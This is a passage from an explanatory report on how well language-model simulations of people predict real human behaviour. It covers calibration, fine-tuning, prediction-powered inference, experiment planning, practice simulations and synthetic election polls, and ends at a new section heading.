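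With examples alone, the simulated English replies shared almost no phrases with the real ones, scoring 0.02 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the English score to 0.24, but the German score rose only from 0.005 to 0.02. Exact wording is a harsh standard because a person could have made the same point in other words, but sentiment showed a similar gap between the languages. After fine-tuning, the correlation between the sentiment of simulated and real replies was 0.59 in English and 0.25 in German. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a simulation in the setting where they use it.

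They also trained a separate model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97.8 percent of the time in English and about 70 percent in German, on a test with equal numbers of posts that users had and hadn't answered. If a user really replies to only 1 post in 100, a model with the English error rate would correctly predict nearly all of the real replies, but for every 100 posts it would also predict about 2.2 replies that never happened. The simulated user would reply about three times as often as the real one, and conversations would spread much too easily.

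Conversation may be the hardest part to simulate. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) compares language models with 187 groups of people who discussed how they would survive if lost at sea. In early trials, the models' discussions took directions that no human discussion had taken, so the researchers gave the models transcripts of the human discussions and asked them only to evaluate each group's members.

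### Has a simulation forecast a real group in advance?

The strongest test would be to publish a simulation's forecast of what a real group will do, then compare it with what the group does. Clear examples are hard to find. Wu and colleagues note that many so-called predictions reproduce events that had already happened, and the language model's training data may describe those events. Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't solve this, since a model can often identify an event from the remaining details.

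One of the closest cases is a design study, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), in which researchers spent a year building simulations with a university's emergency planners. According to *Mechanism Plausibility*, the planners doubted that the simulations could predict anything, even when the agents behaved believably. They began to trust the simulations more after a test based on the university's graduation ceremony, where the simulated behaviour matched what they expected from experience. The planners' agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the simulation correctly forecast a later event.

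The simulations also helped the planners list concerns that they had never written down, such as access to wheelchair ramps during an evacuation. The planners noticed these omissions when the agents did something wrong. An inaccurate simulation can help in this way if its users know enough to recognise the mistakes.

### Exploring what might happen

Many defenders of simulated societies don't claim that the simulations can predict what a real group will do. Wu and colleagues argue that their purpose is to find social patterns and suggest hypotheses, as Schelling's model did without copying any real city. They point out that a simulated group can behave realistically even if its members don't. Simulated birds that follow only three simple rules form convincing flocks, and Schelling's model produces segregation even when all households have the same preferences.

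Their defence requires researchers to report how much the agents vary as well as their average behaviour, and to compare both with people if the question depends on differences between individuals, as it does near a tipping point. If the agents vary too little, researchers should claim only qualitative patterns, such as opinions forming clusters, and not how many people end up in each cluster. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies against this standard. Fourteen compared their averages with human data or published findings, but only nine of those also compared variation. Nine of the 21 studies had questions that depended most on variation, and four of these checked both.

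Taillandier and colleagues would allow exploratory use only if the pattern meets four requirements:

- it appears again when the simulation runs with different random numbers
- it survives a rewording of the prompts
- it appears with other language models
- data from outside the simulation could prove it wrong

They think current methods don't support precise forecasts, such as the result of an election or the impact of a policy. To explain why something happens, they recommend putting language models inside a traditional agent-based model, where explicit rules track money, places and time. They warn that this combination can make a simulation look more rigorous than it is if nobody has validated the agents' decisions.

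They also propose a test of whether the interaction matters. The researcher replaces the language-model agents with simple ones that ignore each other and choose at random, in the same overall proportions. If the same collective pattern appears, the language-model agents' conversations can't explain it.

Ye, Cao and colleagues expect stronger claims to face more checks. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, a claim about causes needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. They reject limiting simulations to suggesting hypotheses, partly because researchers already use them to test policies for online platforms and public health. That use is a good reason to demand better checks, but it isn't evidence that the simulations are reliable enough for this work.

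Passing such checks also doesn't make a simulation accurate. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated their simulations 20 times, the agents responded to their neighbours in almost the same way each time, but they still differed from people.

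## Can human data correct the magnitudes?

The errors in simulated effects differ between models, outcomes and kinds of study, so any correction has to come from data on people. Before anyone takes part in a new study, a researcher can rescale its simulated effect using the results of old experiments, or train the model on old participants' answers. The most dependable correction needs answers from participants in the new study and uses the simulation to estimate the effect more precisely than those answers would alone.

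### A slope from past experiments

A researcher can estimate a calibration slope by simulating experiments whose human results are known. The corrected forecast for a new experiment is its simulated effect multiplied by that slope, plus the fitted line's intercept. Hewitt and colleagues' factor of 0.56 for GPT-4 was a correction of this kind.

A slope from a handful of experiments is very imprecise. With K past effects, and a correlation of r between simulated and human effects, its standard error is about

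slope × √((1 ÷ r² − 1) ÷ (K − 2))

If a regression of real effects on simulated ones has a slope of 0.56 and a correlation of 0.85, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.48 to 0.64 with 70 independent effects. With ten effects, which is more than many organisations have, it runs from 0.28 to 0.84, so a simulated effect of 10 points could correspond to a real effect of anywhere from 3 to 8 points.

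A precisely estimated slope can still be wrong for a new study, because it depends on how strongly people react as well as how strongly the model does. The correction worked well when Shao and colleagues held out each of the GPT-4 studies in turn, but those were all survey experiments on Americans. A new study might differ from them in at least three ways.

The population may differ from the one used to fit the correction. Suppose a model predicts that a message will have a 10-point effect in every country, because the nationality in the persona hardly changes its answers. If the message moves Americans by 5.6 points and Brazilians by 2, the slope fitted to Americans forecasts 5.6 points for Brazil, almost three times the true effect.

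A slope learned from one outcome may not suit another. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated, several interventions raised people's belief in climate change but seemed to reduce their tree planting. If a simulation shows both increasing, no positive slope can correct it, because a positive slope changes the size of an effect but not its direction. Li and Ji note that attitudes and behaviour may be more or less closely linked in other domains, so a slope learned from attitudes has no fixed relation to the right slope for actions.

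The size of an effect also depends on the medium. Perhaps two-thirds of survey participants read a message shown in the survey, but only one passer-by in ten reads it on a poster. If the message affects its readers equally in both places, its average effect is nearly seven times smaller on the street, and a slope estimated from surveys doesn't correct for this difference.

Some researchers calibrate answers instead of effects. They learn a function that turns a simulated answer into the human answer it usually goes with, apply it to everybody in the simulation, and then compare the two groups. The simplest such function is a straight line:

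human answer = α + β × simulated answer

If α and β are the same in the treated and control groups, the true effect is β times the simulated one. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* tests this approach on artificial data that satisfy its assumptions. The raw simulated effect averaged about 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, and calibration recovered the true effect almost exactly. Calibration also worked when the relationship was curved.

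But if α is 0.1 higher in the treated group, the corrected effect will be 0.1 too low, however many answers from untreated people went into the calibration.

### Training on past answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a training set of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Each example contains a participant's demographics, what they read or saw, a question and their answer. An AI agent wrote code to convert each study's files into this format, and succeeded for 210 of the 321 studies it tried.

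The team fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. They scored individual answers as Peng and colleagues did for digital twins, with partial credit for near misses. They compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated answers would have to move along the response scale to match the human distribution, as a fraction of the scale.

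The table shows Qwen's results on the 40 unseen studies. In the second kind of training, each pair of answers had one from a person and one from somebody with a different profile, and the model learned to make the person's own answer more likely.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy on individuals | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 72.9% | 0.205 |
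| Qwen trained on people's answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen trained on pairs of answers | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Guessing evenly across the scale | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Human answers, resampled | | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen's distributions were no closer to the human ones than even guessing was. Training on people's answers cut the distance by 26 percent, which took it about two-thirds of the way to the level that resampled human data reach, and 13 percent below GPT-4o's. (The abstract of Kolluri and colleagues' conference version gives these gains as 36 and 15 percent.)

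The same training made predictions of individuals worse, which can happen when a model matches the spread of answers in a group. Suppose that of ten men with the same profile, five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that reproduces those proportions will often give a man another man's answer, which can be two points off, while a model that always predicts 1 is never more than one point off. GPT-4o was closer to the second kind. Its answers had a standard deviation of 0.154 of the scale, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama.

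Restoring the spread should make estimates of Cohen's d more accurate. If GPT-4o's answers are equally compressed within each condition, they would inflate d by about a quarter even when the raw difference is right, whereas the fine-tuned model's answers would not.

Kolluri and colleagues measured errors in answers and distributions, not in treatment effects, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning also corrected the raw differences. The distances they report don't rule out large errors in the effects. If the simulated distributions for two groups are each 0.15 from the human ones, the difference between the groups could be off by up to 30 points on a 100-point scale. The actual errors are probably far smaller, but they could still matter because most real effects are only a few points.

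The improvement was larger in a second test, in which the team trained Llama on three-quarters of the conditions in each study and tested it on the rest. The distance fell by 71 percent, from 0.219 to 0.063. It fell by 49 percent when they held out questions instead of conditions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may predict how a treatment shifts answers but get the baseline answers wrong. However, most treatments barely change the answers, so a model could also do very well on a held-out condition by repeating the distribution it had learned from the other conditions, which amounts to predicting no effect. Scoring that strategy alongside the model would show how much of the 71 percent reduction comes from predicting treatment effects.

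The gains from adding participants levelled off once the training data included about 10 percent of each study's participants, though Kolluri and colleagues think larger models might benefit from more. All the data come from Americans answering closed questions.

### Does training improve the effects themselves?

The best evidence that human data can correct the magnitudes comes from Ye and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model, Chiron, had a much smaller average error in Cohen's d than the leading general models. Journals rarely publish participants' individual answers, so the team constructed them for 63 published experiments. They took answers generated by various language models and edited as few as possible until each group's mean, spread and effect matched the published figures. All the artificial participants in a condition share one prompt but give different answers, which teaches the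 model to produce a range of answers.

On experiments Chiron had not seen, its effects correlated at 0.87 with the human ones, compared with 0.54 to 0.70 for the other models. Chiron got the direction right for 38 of 42 effects, while the other models got 33 to 35 right. The improvement in d could come from better raw differences, a better spread or both.

The test of effect sizes was small, and Chiron's average error of 0.22 is as large as many of the effects that social scientists look for. Ye and colleagues also compared Chiron only with other language models, and not with a forecast that gave every effect the same modest size, which might have done fairly well.

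Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that in both of its main comparisons, the model's average answers to the questions were further from people's average answers after fine-tuning, and less correlated with them. The model also became worse at capturing how individual people's answers to particular questions differ from those averages. A team that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test how well it predicts the quantity they plan to use, on studies left out of the training.

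### Choosing instructions that carry over

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, leave the model unchanged and use human data to choose its instructions. The danger is that with enough attempts, somebody will always find a prompt that fits the data. Suppose people who can share $20 with a stranger give between $6 and $9. An agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 matches them perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well and still work in the $5 game.

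Manning and Horton therefore take their candidate prompts from a theory of the behaviour they want to simulate, fit them to one game and test them on others. They start with the 11-to-20 game, in which each player picks a number in that range and receives that amount, plus a bonus if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. GPT-4o picked 19 in 87 percent of its plays. In the theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. Someone who doesn't think ahead picks 20, someone who expects that picks 19, and so on.

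The team wrote ten prompts describing different depths of reasoning and calculated the mixture that best matched 108 human players. Agents that think one to three steps ahead received 47 percent of the weight, and agents that vary between zero and five steps received a third. The team measured the fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match people's choices exactly and grows as people make choices the prediction treated as unlikely. The mixture reduced the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3.

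They then tried the same mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs, where it reduced the divergence by 84 and 71 percent. Prompts that weren't based on theory failed this check. A set of ten agents, each told to always pick a particular number, had matched the original game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. With historical figures as personas, 89 percent of the weight went to Julius Caesar, and the fit was poor even in the original game.

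The team tested the agents on four new games that nobody had played before. The agents made their choices before the team recruited 955 people to play. The chosen mixture diverged 53 to 73 percent less from the human choices than plain GPT-4o did. In two of the four games, it predicted the new players' choices better than the original human data did.

Manning and Horton next defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the payoffs and the rule for the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as plain GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o gave a choice a 10 percent chance, the agents would typically give it about 15 percent. The same ratio was 1.38 against the game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 against an established psychological model of strategic reasoning.

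Because the 1,500 games were drawn at random, the confidence intervals around these results apply to the whole family of games, including those nobody played. Hullman and colleagues point out that this holds even if the model has memorized some of the games. The intervals don't apply to games outside the family, let alone to vaccination messages. The ratios show that the agents predicted better than the alternatives, but not whether their predictions were close enough to rely on. Manning and Horton also didn't test whether the agents got the size of a treatment effect right.

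Random sampling could make a calibration slope more trustworthy, though. A clinic could list every reminder it might send, combining different senders, wordings and times of day, then test a random selection on patients. A slope estimated from those results would apply on average to the untested reminders, as long as the patients, the outcome and the model stayed the same.

### Adding people from the study itself

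When some people have taken part in the new study, researchers can measure the simulation's error there directly. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It needs a prediction for every human participant as well as predictions for a much larger simulated sample from the same population. The basic estimate of an average is

estimate = mean prediction in the large sample + mean of (human answer − prediction) in the small sample

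Suppose 10,000 simulated people rate their support for a policy at 64 points on average. The researcher also surveys 200 real people, who average 58, while the model's predictions for those same 200 average 63. The model overestimates support by 5 points among the people surveyed, so the corrected estimate is 64 − 5 = 59.

This works however poor the predictions are. If the model's predictions are 30 points too high for everybody, the mean of the large sample is also 30 points too high, and the correction subtracts those 30 points to leave the human average. Errors that vary from person to person also cancel on average, because both samples come from the same population and so have the same average error.

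To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher calculates separate estimates for the treated and control groups, then subtracts the control estimate from the treated one. If the simulation exaggerates the effect by 10 points, the exaggeration appears in both terms of the treated group's estimate and cancels out.

Bad predictions do cost precision. When human answers and predictions are unrelated, subtracting one from the other only adds noise, and the result can be less precise than the plain human average. Researchers avoid this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

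estimate = human mean − λ × (mean prediction for the people surveyed − mean prediction in the large sample)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 leaves out the simulation. In the example, the model predicted slightly lower support among the 200 people surveyed than in the population (63 compared with 64), which suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly too many opponents. The estimate therefore rises slightly above 58, by an amount that depends on λ.

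With unlimited predictions, the best weight is

λ = ρ × (spread of human answers ÷ spread of predictions)

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers across people in the same condition. If ρ is 0.2 and the predictions are 60 percent as spread out as the answers, the best weight is a third. A weight of 1 would make the variance of the estimate 12 percent higher than with no simulation at all. The best weight also undoes any error of scale, since doubling every prediction simply halves λ.

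### How many participants is a prediction worth?

Predictions with a correlation of ρ account for a share ρ² of the variance in people's answers. With the best weight and unlimited predictions, only the rest contributes to the uncertainty, so n people give as precise an estimate as

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

people would without the simulation.

| Correlation ρ | Gain in effective participants | People needed to match 1,000 |
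|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 990 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.35 | 14% | 878 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 426% | 190 |

Only the correlation across individuals matters here. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 across the effects of different experiments is irrelevant, because a model can rank experiments well and still predict poorly which participants will give high answers. Peng's digital twins had a correlation of about 0.2 in new studies. With that correlation, a researcher who needs the precision of 1,000 participants still has to recruit 960.

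The gains in practice have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and others that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. With N predictions instead of an unlimited number, the formula becomes

n ÷ (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + n))

which puts the correlation in that study at roughly 0.35. By the same formula, unlimited predictions would have raised the total only to about 11,420, so running more simulations would have been almost pointless. In another application, with 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent.

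Better models should raise these figures, but people's inconsistency limits how far. In Park's economic games, participants' first and second choices correlated at only 0.44. Even a perfect prediction of each person's typical choice would therefore correlate at about 0.66 (√0.44) with any single choice, which would make each participant worth 1.8 participants.

### Two standards of proof

Hullman and colleagues use this method to contrast heuristic validation with statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then use the simulation in place of people in a related setting. Rescaling, fine-tuning and prompt selection may improve that agreement, but on their own they still require the researcher to assume that it carries over to the related setting. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human answers in the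 setting they care about and use them to remove the simulation's error from the estimate.

Heuristic validation gives valid estimates only under strict conditions. One is that the model's training data must not include any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise, unless the researcher has sampled at random from a defined family of scenarios, as Manning and Horton did. Developers of the largest models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can hardly ever check this condition.

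Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. If a model slightly overestimates Democrats' donations and underestimates Republicans', its average error can be zero while its estimate of the gap between the parties is wrong. Even a highly accurate model can produce biased estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model labelled data with 90 percent accuracy, but a regression on those labels had a bias of about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Confirming that the errors are harmless requires human data on the question being studied, and a researcher with enough of that data can answer the question without the simulation.

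Statistical calibration doesn't require an accurate model, but it does assume that the human participants and the simulated ones come from the same population, or that the researcher can reweight them to match. Suppose a model's estimates are 5 points too high for students and 1 point too high for adults in general. A researcher who measures the error on students and applies it to a simulation of all adults will subtract 4 points too many.

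The model also must not have learned from the participants whose answers are used to correct it. Otherwise its error would be smaller on them than on everyone else, and the correction would be too small. A team that fine-tunes a model on a pilot study therefore has to measure the error on people who weren't in the pilot. This condition is much weaker than the one for heuristic validation, because the model's training data can include descriptions of similar studies.

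Some calibration methods require more assumptions than the prediction-powered estimate does. One uses the human sample to learn how the simulation's error depends on the person and the question, then subtracts the expected error from each prediction. This method gives the right answer only if the researcher has modelled the error accurately.

Hullman and colleagues themselves raise a practical objection to all these methods. Measuring the error well takes a fair number of participants, and a researcher who has recruited them may be content to analyse their answers alone. The extra work makes more sense where they are expensive to recruit and precision matters a great deal, as in trials of health interventions.

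### Predictions inside a randomized experiment

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, apply the idea to randomized experiments. They regard replacing participants with simulated ones as unreliable, and treat predictions as an additional measurement instead. In their design, the researcher has a prediction for everybody in the experiment but observes the outcome for only some of them.

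Van Loon and Kanopka derive a family of estimators for the average treatment effect and work out when each improves precision. Some versions tune the predictions separately for each arm of the experiment, which could help if, for example, the model predicts untreated people better than treated ones. Under the conditions of the design, all the estimators are unbiased in samples of any size, while the usual guarantee for prediction-powered inference holds only as samples grow large. An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but its estimate from any single experiment can still be wrong. They also provide software for choosing an estimator and dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

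*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) takes a similar approach and lets the calibration vary between participants. In simulations modelled on a real trial, this method reduced the variance of the estimates and made it easier to detect differences in how people respond to treatment, even when the language model's predictions were biased.

Statisticians have long done something similar without language models, using regression to adjust an experiment's results for facts recorded before it began, such as each participant's earlier score on the same outcome. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) shows that a researcher can add a language model's prediction for each participant to this regression as another variable. Poor predictions then do no harm, provided the model has no access to any participant's outcome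 or group assignment.

This makes it harder for the simulation to help, because its predictions have to add something to what the researcher already knows. Suppose a language model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, but only at 0.1 once the analysis accounts for people's earlier scores. Using the predictions is then equivalent to adding 1 percent more participants, rather than 33 percent. In the paper's test on data from a technology platform, the predictions added little to what users' earlier behaviour had already shown.

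## Which uses need only plausible agents, and which need correct magnitudes?

Collecting human data to correct a simulation takes time and money, and many uses don't need the correction. Game makers don't need to know whether real pharmacists live like John Lin, the simulated pharmacist in Smallville. But a researcher who plans an experiment around a simulated effect can waste most of the budget if that effect is twice the real one.

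A simulation only needs to be accurate enough that its errors don't change the user's decision. If it is wrong in a particular way, such as doubling every effect, but the user would have made the same decision with the correct figures, then that use doesn't require that kind of accuracy.

| What must be right | Use | An error that does no harm | An error that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
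| Believability | Game characters and stories | A character makes a choice that few people would make | Players stop believing in the character |
| Believability | Filling a prototype social platform | Trolls are ten times too common | The problems that appear could never happen |
| Direction | Deciding whether an idea deserves a test | The benefit is five times too large | The idea does harm |
| Rank | Choosing messages to test on people | Every effect is doubled | The best message ranks near the bottom |
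| Rank | Choosing which studies to replicate first | All the studies look somewhat too sound | The most doubtful studies rank last |
| Magnitude | Planning a sample size | The effect is off by a few percent | The effect is doubled |
| Magnitude | Cost-benefit analysis and policy impact | The effect is too large, but the real one still covers the cost | The real effect doesn't cover the cost |
| Magnitude | Polls and demand forecasts | Individual errors cancel out | Every answer is 5 points too favourable |

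How large an error is tolerable depends on how serious a mistake would be and on whether anyone will test the idea on people before acting on it, so the rule alone doesn't determine it.

### When believability is enough

In the lecture that contrasted believability with accuracy, Park listed games, storytelling and AI companions as uses for believable agents. Believability is enough for games and stories, because the audience decides whether a character works. It is less clearly enough for companions. Users can tell whether a companion is pleasant to talk to, but only a study of people can show whether months of talking to it make them less lonely.

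*Social Simulacra* (2022) applies believable agents to the design of online communities. Many problems appear only once a platform has a lot of users, when its design is harder to change. A designer describes a community's purpose, its rules and the kinds of people who might join. A language model then invents thousands of members and writes their posts and replies, including antisocial ones. In the paper's tests, people often couldn't tell the generated behaviour from that of real communities, and designers used it to refine their designs.

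Believable agents are enough when a forum designer wants a list of things that could happen. If simulated members of a gardening forum start advertising pesticides, the designer can see that real members might do the same and add a rule against it. The designer hardly needs to know how often this would happen, but a company that used the same simulated posts to decide how many moderators to hire would. A designer also can't conclude from a peaceful simulation that the real forum will be peaceful, since the model may generate posts that are more polite than those real members would write.

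### Choosing what to test

Suppose a charity has ten appeals for money and can afford to test three of them on donors. If a simulation doubles every effect, the charity will test the same three appeals as it would have with the correct effects.

The test on donors will expose a useless appeal that the simulation ranked highly, but if the simulation ranks the best appeal seventh, nobody tests it and nobody discovers the mistake. The charity could guard against this by including one low-ranked appeal in the test. A single comparison would be weak evidence, but repeating this over several campaigns would show whether higher-ranked appeals tend to do better with donors.

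Rankings are also less reliable when a model overestimates the effects of some kinds of treatment more than others. GPT did this in Li and Ji's climate simulation. Ranking the texts by predicted effect on belief would have favoured those that asked people to imagine something over those about culture and group norms by almost 7 points.

Choosing which published studies to replicate is a similar problem. Anthis and colleagues suggest re-running studies with simulated participants to raise or lower confidence in the results. Suppose that 50 of 100 published findings are real, and that a simulation reproduces 90 percent of the real findings and 70 percent of the false ones. The second rate is high because simulations often show effects where people show none. The simulation then fails to reproduce 20 findings, of which 15 are false, so a funder who replicated those 20 first would expect to find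 more false results than one who chose 20 at random. But 35 of the 80 findings it reproduces are also false, so a successful simulated replication is only weak evidence that a finding is real.

### Planning an experiment

Researchers usually want an experiment to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of giving a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With two equal groups and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

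2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If a simulation predicts a d of 0.4, the researcher will recruit 98 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, the experiment needs 392.

With 98 people per group, the standard error of the measured effect is about 0.14, so only a measured effect above 0.28 (1.96 × 0.14) will be significant. The true effect is 0.2, so the experiment will detect it only if chance pushes the measurement above 0.28, which happens about 29 percent of the time. The table shows the results of other predictions for the same true effect.

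| Simulated effect (d) | People recruited per group | Chance of detecting the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 392 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 174 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 98 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 16 | 8% |

The last row shows roughly what would happen with Park's digital twins running on Opus 5.5, whose predicted effects were typically about five times too large. Predicting too small an effect wastes money, but the experiment still detects the effect.

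An experiment planned from an inflated prediction can also seem to confirm it. With 98 people per group, the significant results will average about 0.37, because only overestimates reach significance. A researcher who got a significant result would think the simulation's prediction of 0.4 was nearly right. The other 71 percent of the time, the result would not be significant, and the researcher might abandon a treatment that works.

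Anthis and colleagues say that simulated pilot studies can already estimate effect sizes for a later human study. That seems too generous, though a small pilot with people is no better. With 20 people per group, the standard error is about 0.32, so a true effect of 0.2 could easily be estimated as −0.4 or 0.8. It is safer to choose the smallest effect worth finding and recruit enough people to detect it, which requires no forecast. Even the direct forecasts that Vivalt tested should be used carefully. If the true effect is 0.2, a forecast that is too high by 0.053, GPT-6 Astra's median error, would lead researchers to recruit 245 people per group instead of 392, cutting the power from 80 to 60 percent.

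Cost-benefit analysis is just as sensitive to errors in magnitude. Suppose a city is considering a vaccination reminder that costs $3 per person, and values each extra vaccination at $100. A simulation predicts that the reminder will raise vaccination by 4 percentage points, which is worth $4 per person, so the city sends it. If the real effect is 2 points, the city loses $1 per person. Even if the simulation correctly identified the best of five possible reminders, the city would have done better to send none.

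### Practising on simulated people

Park also listed "rehearsal spaces" as a use for believable agents, citing systems in which people practise on simulated patients or argue with simulated opponents. But people practise in order to do better with real people, so a convincing partner may not be enough.

Some of the benefit of practising with simulated patients probably depends only on believability. A medical student who has never given a patient bad news can get used to saying the words aloud. Other lessons depend on how the simulated patient reacts. A trainee who tries a blunt question and then a gentle one learns from the difference between the two replies, which is a small treatment effect. The simulation has to get the direction of that difference right. Suppose the simulated patient reveals more after the gentle question. If real patients do too, the trainee learns the right lesson,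 even if the simulation exaggerates the difference. If real patients respond better to the blunt question, the trainee learns a bad habit.

A simulated patient who reveals everything no matter what the trainee asks would teach nothing about asking questions, and might make the trainee overconfident. This is a risk because language models tend to be too agreeable, which Anthis and colleagues call sycophancy. Experts can make a simulated patient more difficult, for example with *Roleplay-doh*, a system in Park's lecture that lets them build patients by giving the model principles to follow. Their approval still shows only that the simulated patient behaves as a real patient might.

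The best test is to train people in different ways and then watch them deal with a real person. Shaikh and colleagues did this with *Rehearsal* (2024), which Park also cited, a system that lets people practise conflicts with a simulated opponent, try alternative replies and get feedback. Forty participants then faced a staged conflict with somebody working for the researchers. Those who had practised with the simulation used fewer competitive and more cooperative tactics than those who had studied lecture material on the same theory. This is good evidence that practice with a simulated person can carry over to a human encounter. It doesn't show how much the simulated opponent contributed, because practising with another student and getting the same feedback might have worked equally well. It is also easier to stay calm in a staged conflict than in one with a spouse or a manager.

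### Simulated users of software

Developers can have agents try out a product before customers do. How closely the agents must resemble customers depends largely on whether somebody can confirm what the agents find. If an agent takes an odd route through an online shop and the payment page crashes, a programmer can repeat the steps and fix the fault, even if the agent behaves nothing like a customer.

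Survey designers can use simulated respondents in the same way. Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a 2026 report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), list testing a questionnaire before fieldwork as one of three uses. The test can reveal broken skip patterns, such as asking non-smokers how many cigarettes they smoke.

Usability is harder to check this way. Agents may find a cancel button that confuses half of all customers, or miss one that customers find at once. A developer who sees an agent get lost still has a reason to look at the page. But a company choosing the design that will sell more needs the simulation to rank the designs correctly, and one deciding whether a redesign is worth its cost needs an accurate estimate of how much sales would change.

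Developers also use simulated customers to test chatbots, but the agents' writing style can distort the result. A chatbot that handles a language model's long, polite messages well may fail when a real customer types three misspelt words. A company comparing two chatbots will still choose the better one if the test inflates both scores equally, but if one copes much better with short, careless messages, the test may favour the other.

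### Synthetic polls

In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure showing that most people trust their doctors and nurses, and presented it as a finding about American adults. According to the New Statesman (2026), the figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates people to predict things such as election results. Tangermann, in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, reports that Axios later added a note that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm".

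A poll has no treatment, so its standard is statistical realism. The magnitude has to be right because a few points can separate a majority from a minority. Some simulated polls are accurate to within a few points, but only on certain questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe trying to build the best synthetic poll they could. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the result.

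One study drew 1,000 adult citizens from American census records and used statistical models, fitted to data from about 15,000 survey respondents, to assign each one a likely party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each agent was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 percentage points. The error was 1.8 points for which party people would vote for in Congress and 2.1 for approval of President Trump, about as much as a second poll of 1,000 people might differ from the first. It rose to 11.0 points for a question about the federal budget and 12.8 for how much people had heard about a recent American military strike in Venezuela.

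The simulation was most accurate on presidential approval and congressional vote, where it was least needed. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95 percent of the variation in these two measures, and pollsters already ask about both constantly. Running 5,000 agents instead of 500 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers less accurate, because the agents treated the national figures in the news as instructions and all shifted their answers towards them.

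In November the same team published *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which tested forecasts they had fixed five weeks before the vote. GPT-6 Sol estimated the votes of 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with competitive races. The table compares the results with polling averages from the same day. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
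|---|---|---|
| Typical (root mean square) error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error once the lean is removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Fourteen races are too few to show that polling averages are always more accurate than synthetic polls, and an average of several polls is harder to beat than a single poll. But polling averages are free, so a synthetic poll has to beat them to be worth buying.

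Researchers disagree about how synthetic polls distort differences between groups. In the Senate test, the simulation usually got the direction of these differences right but made them too small. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a large non-profit polling organisation, found that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of their report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that simulated respondents instead tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

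How the model is asked might explain some of this. A model that gives cautious probabilities for each agent will pull every group towards the middle, while one that must choose a single answer may give everyone in a group that group's most common answer. Whatever the cause, a user can't apply one standard correction to the gaps between groups.

### What the companies and the pollsters' bodies say

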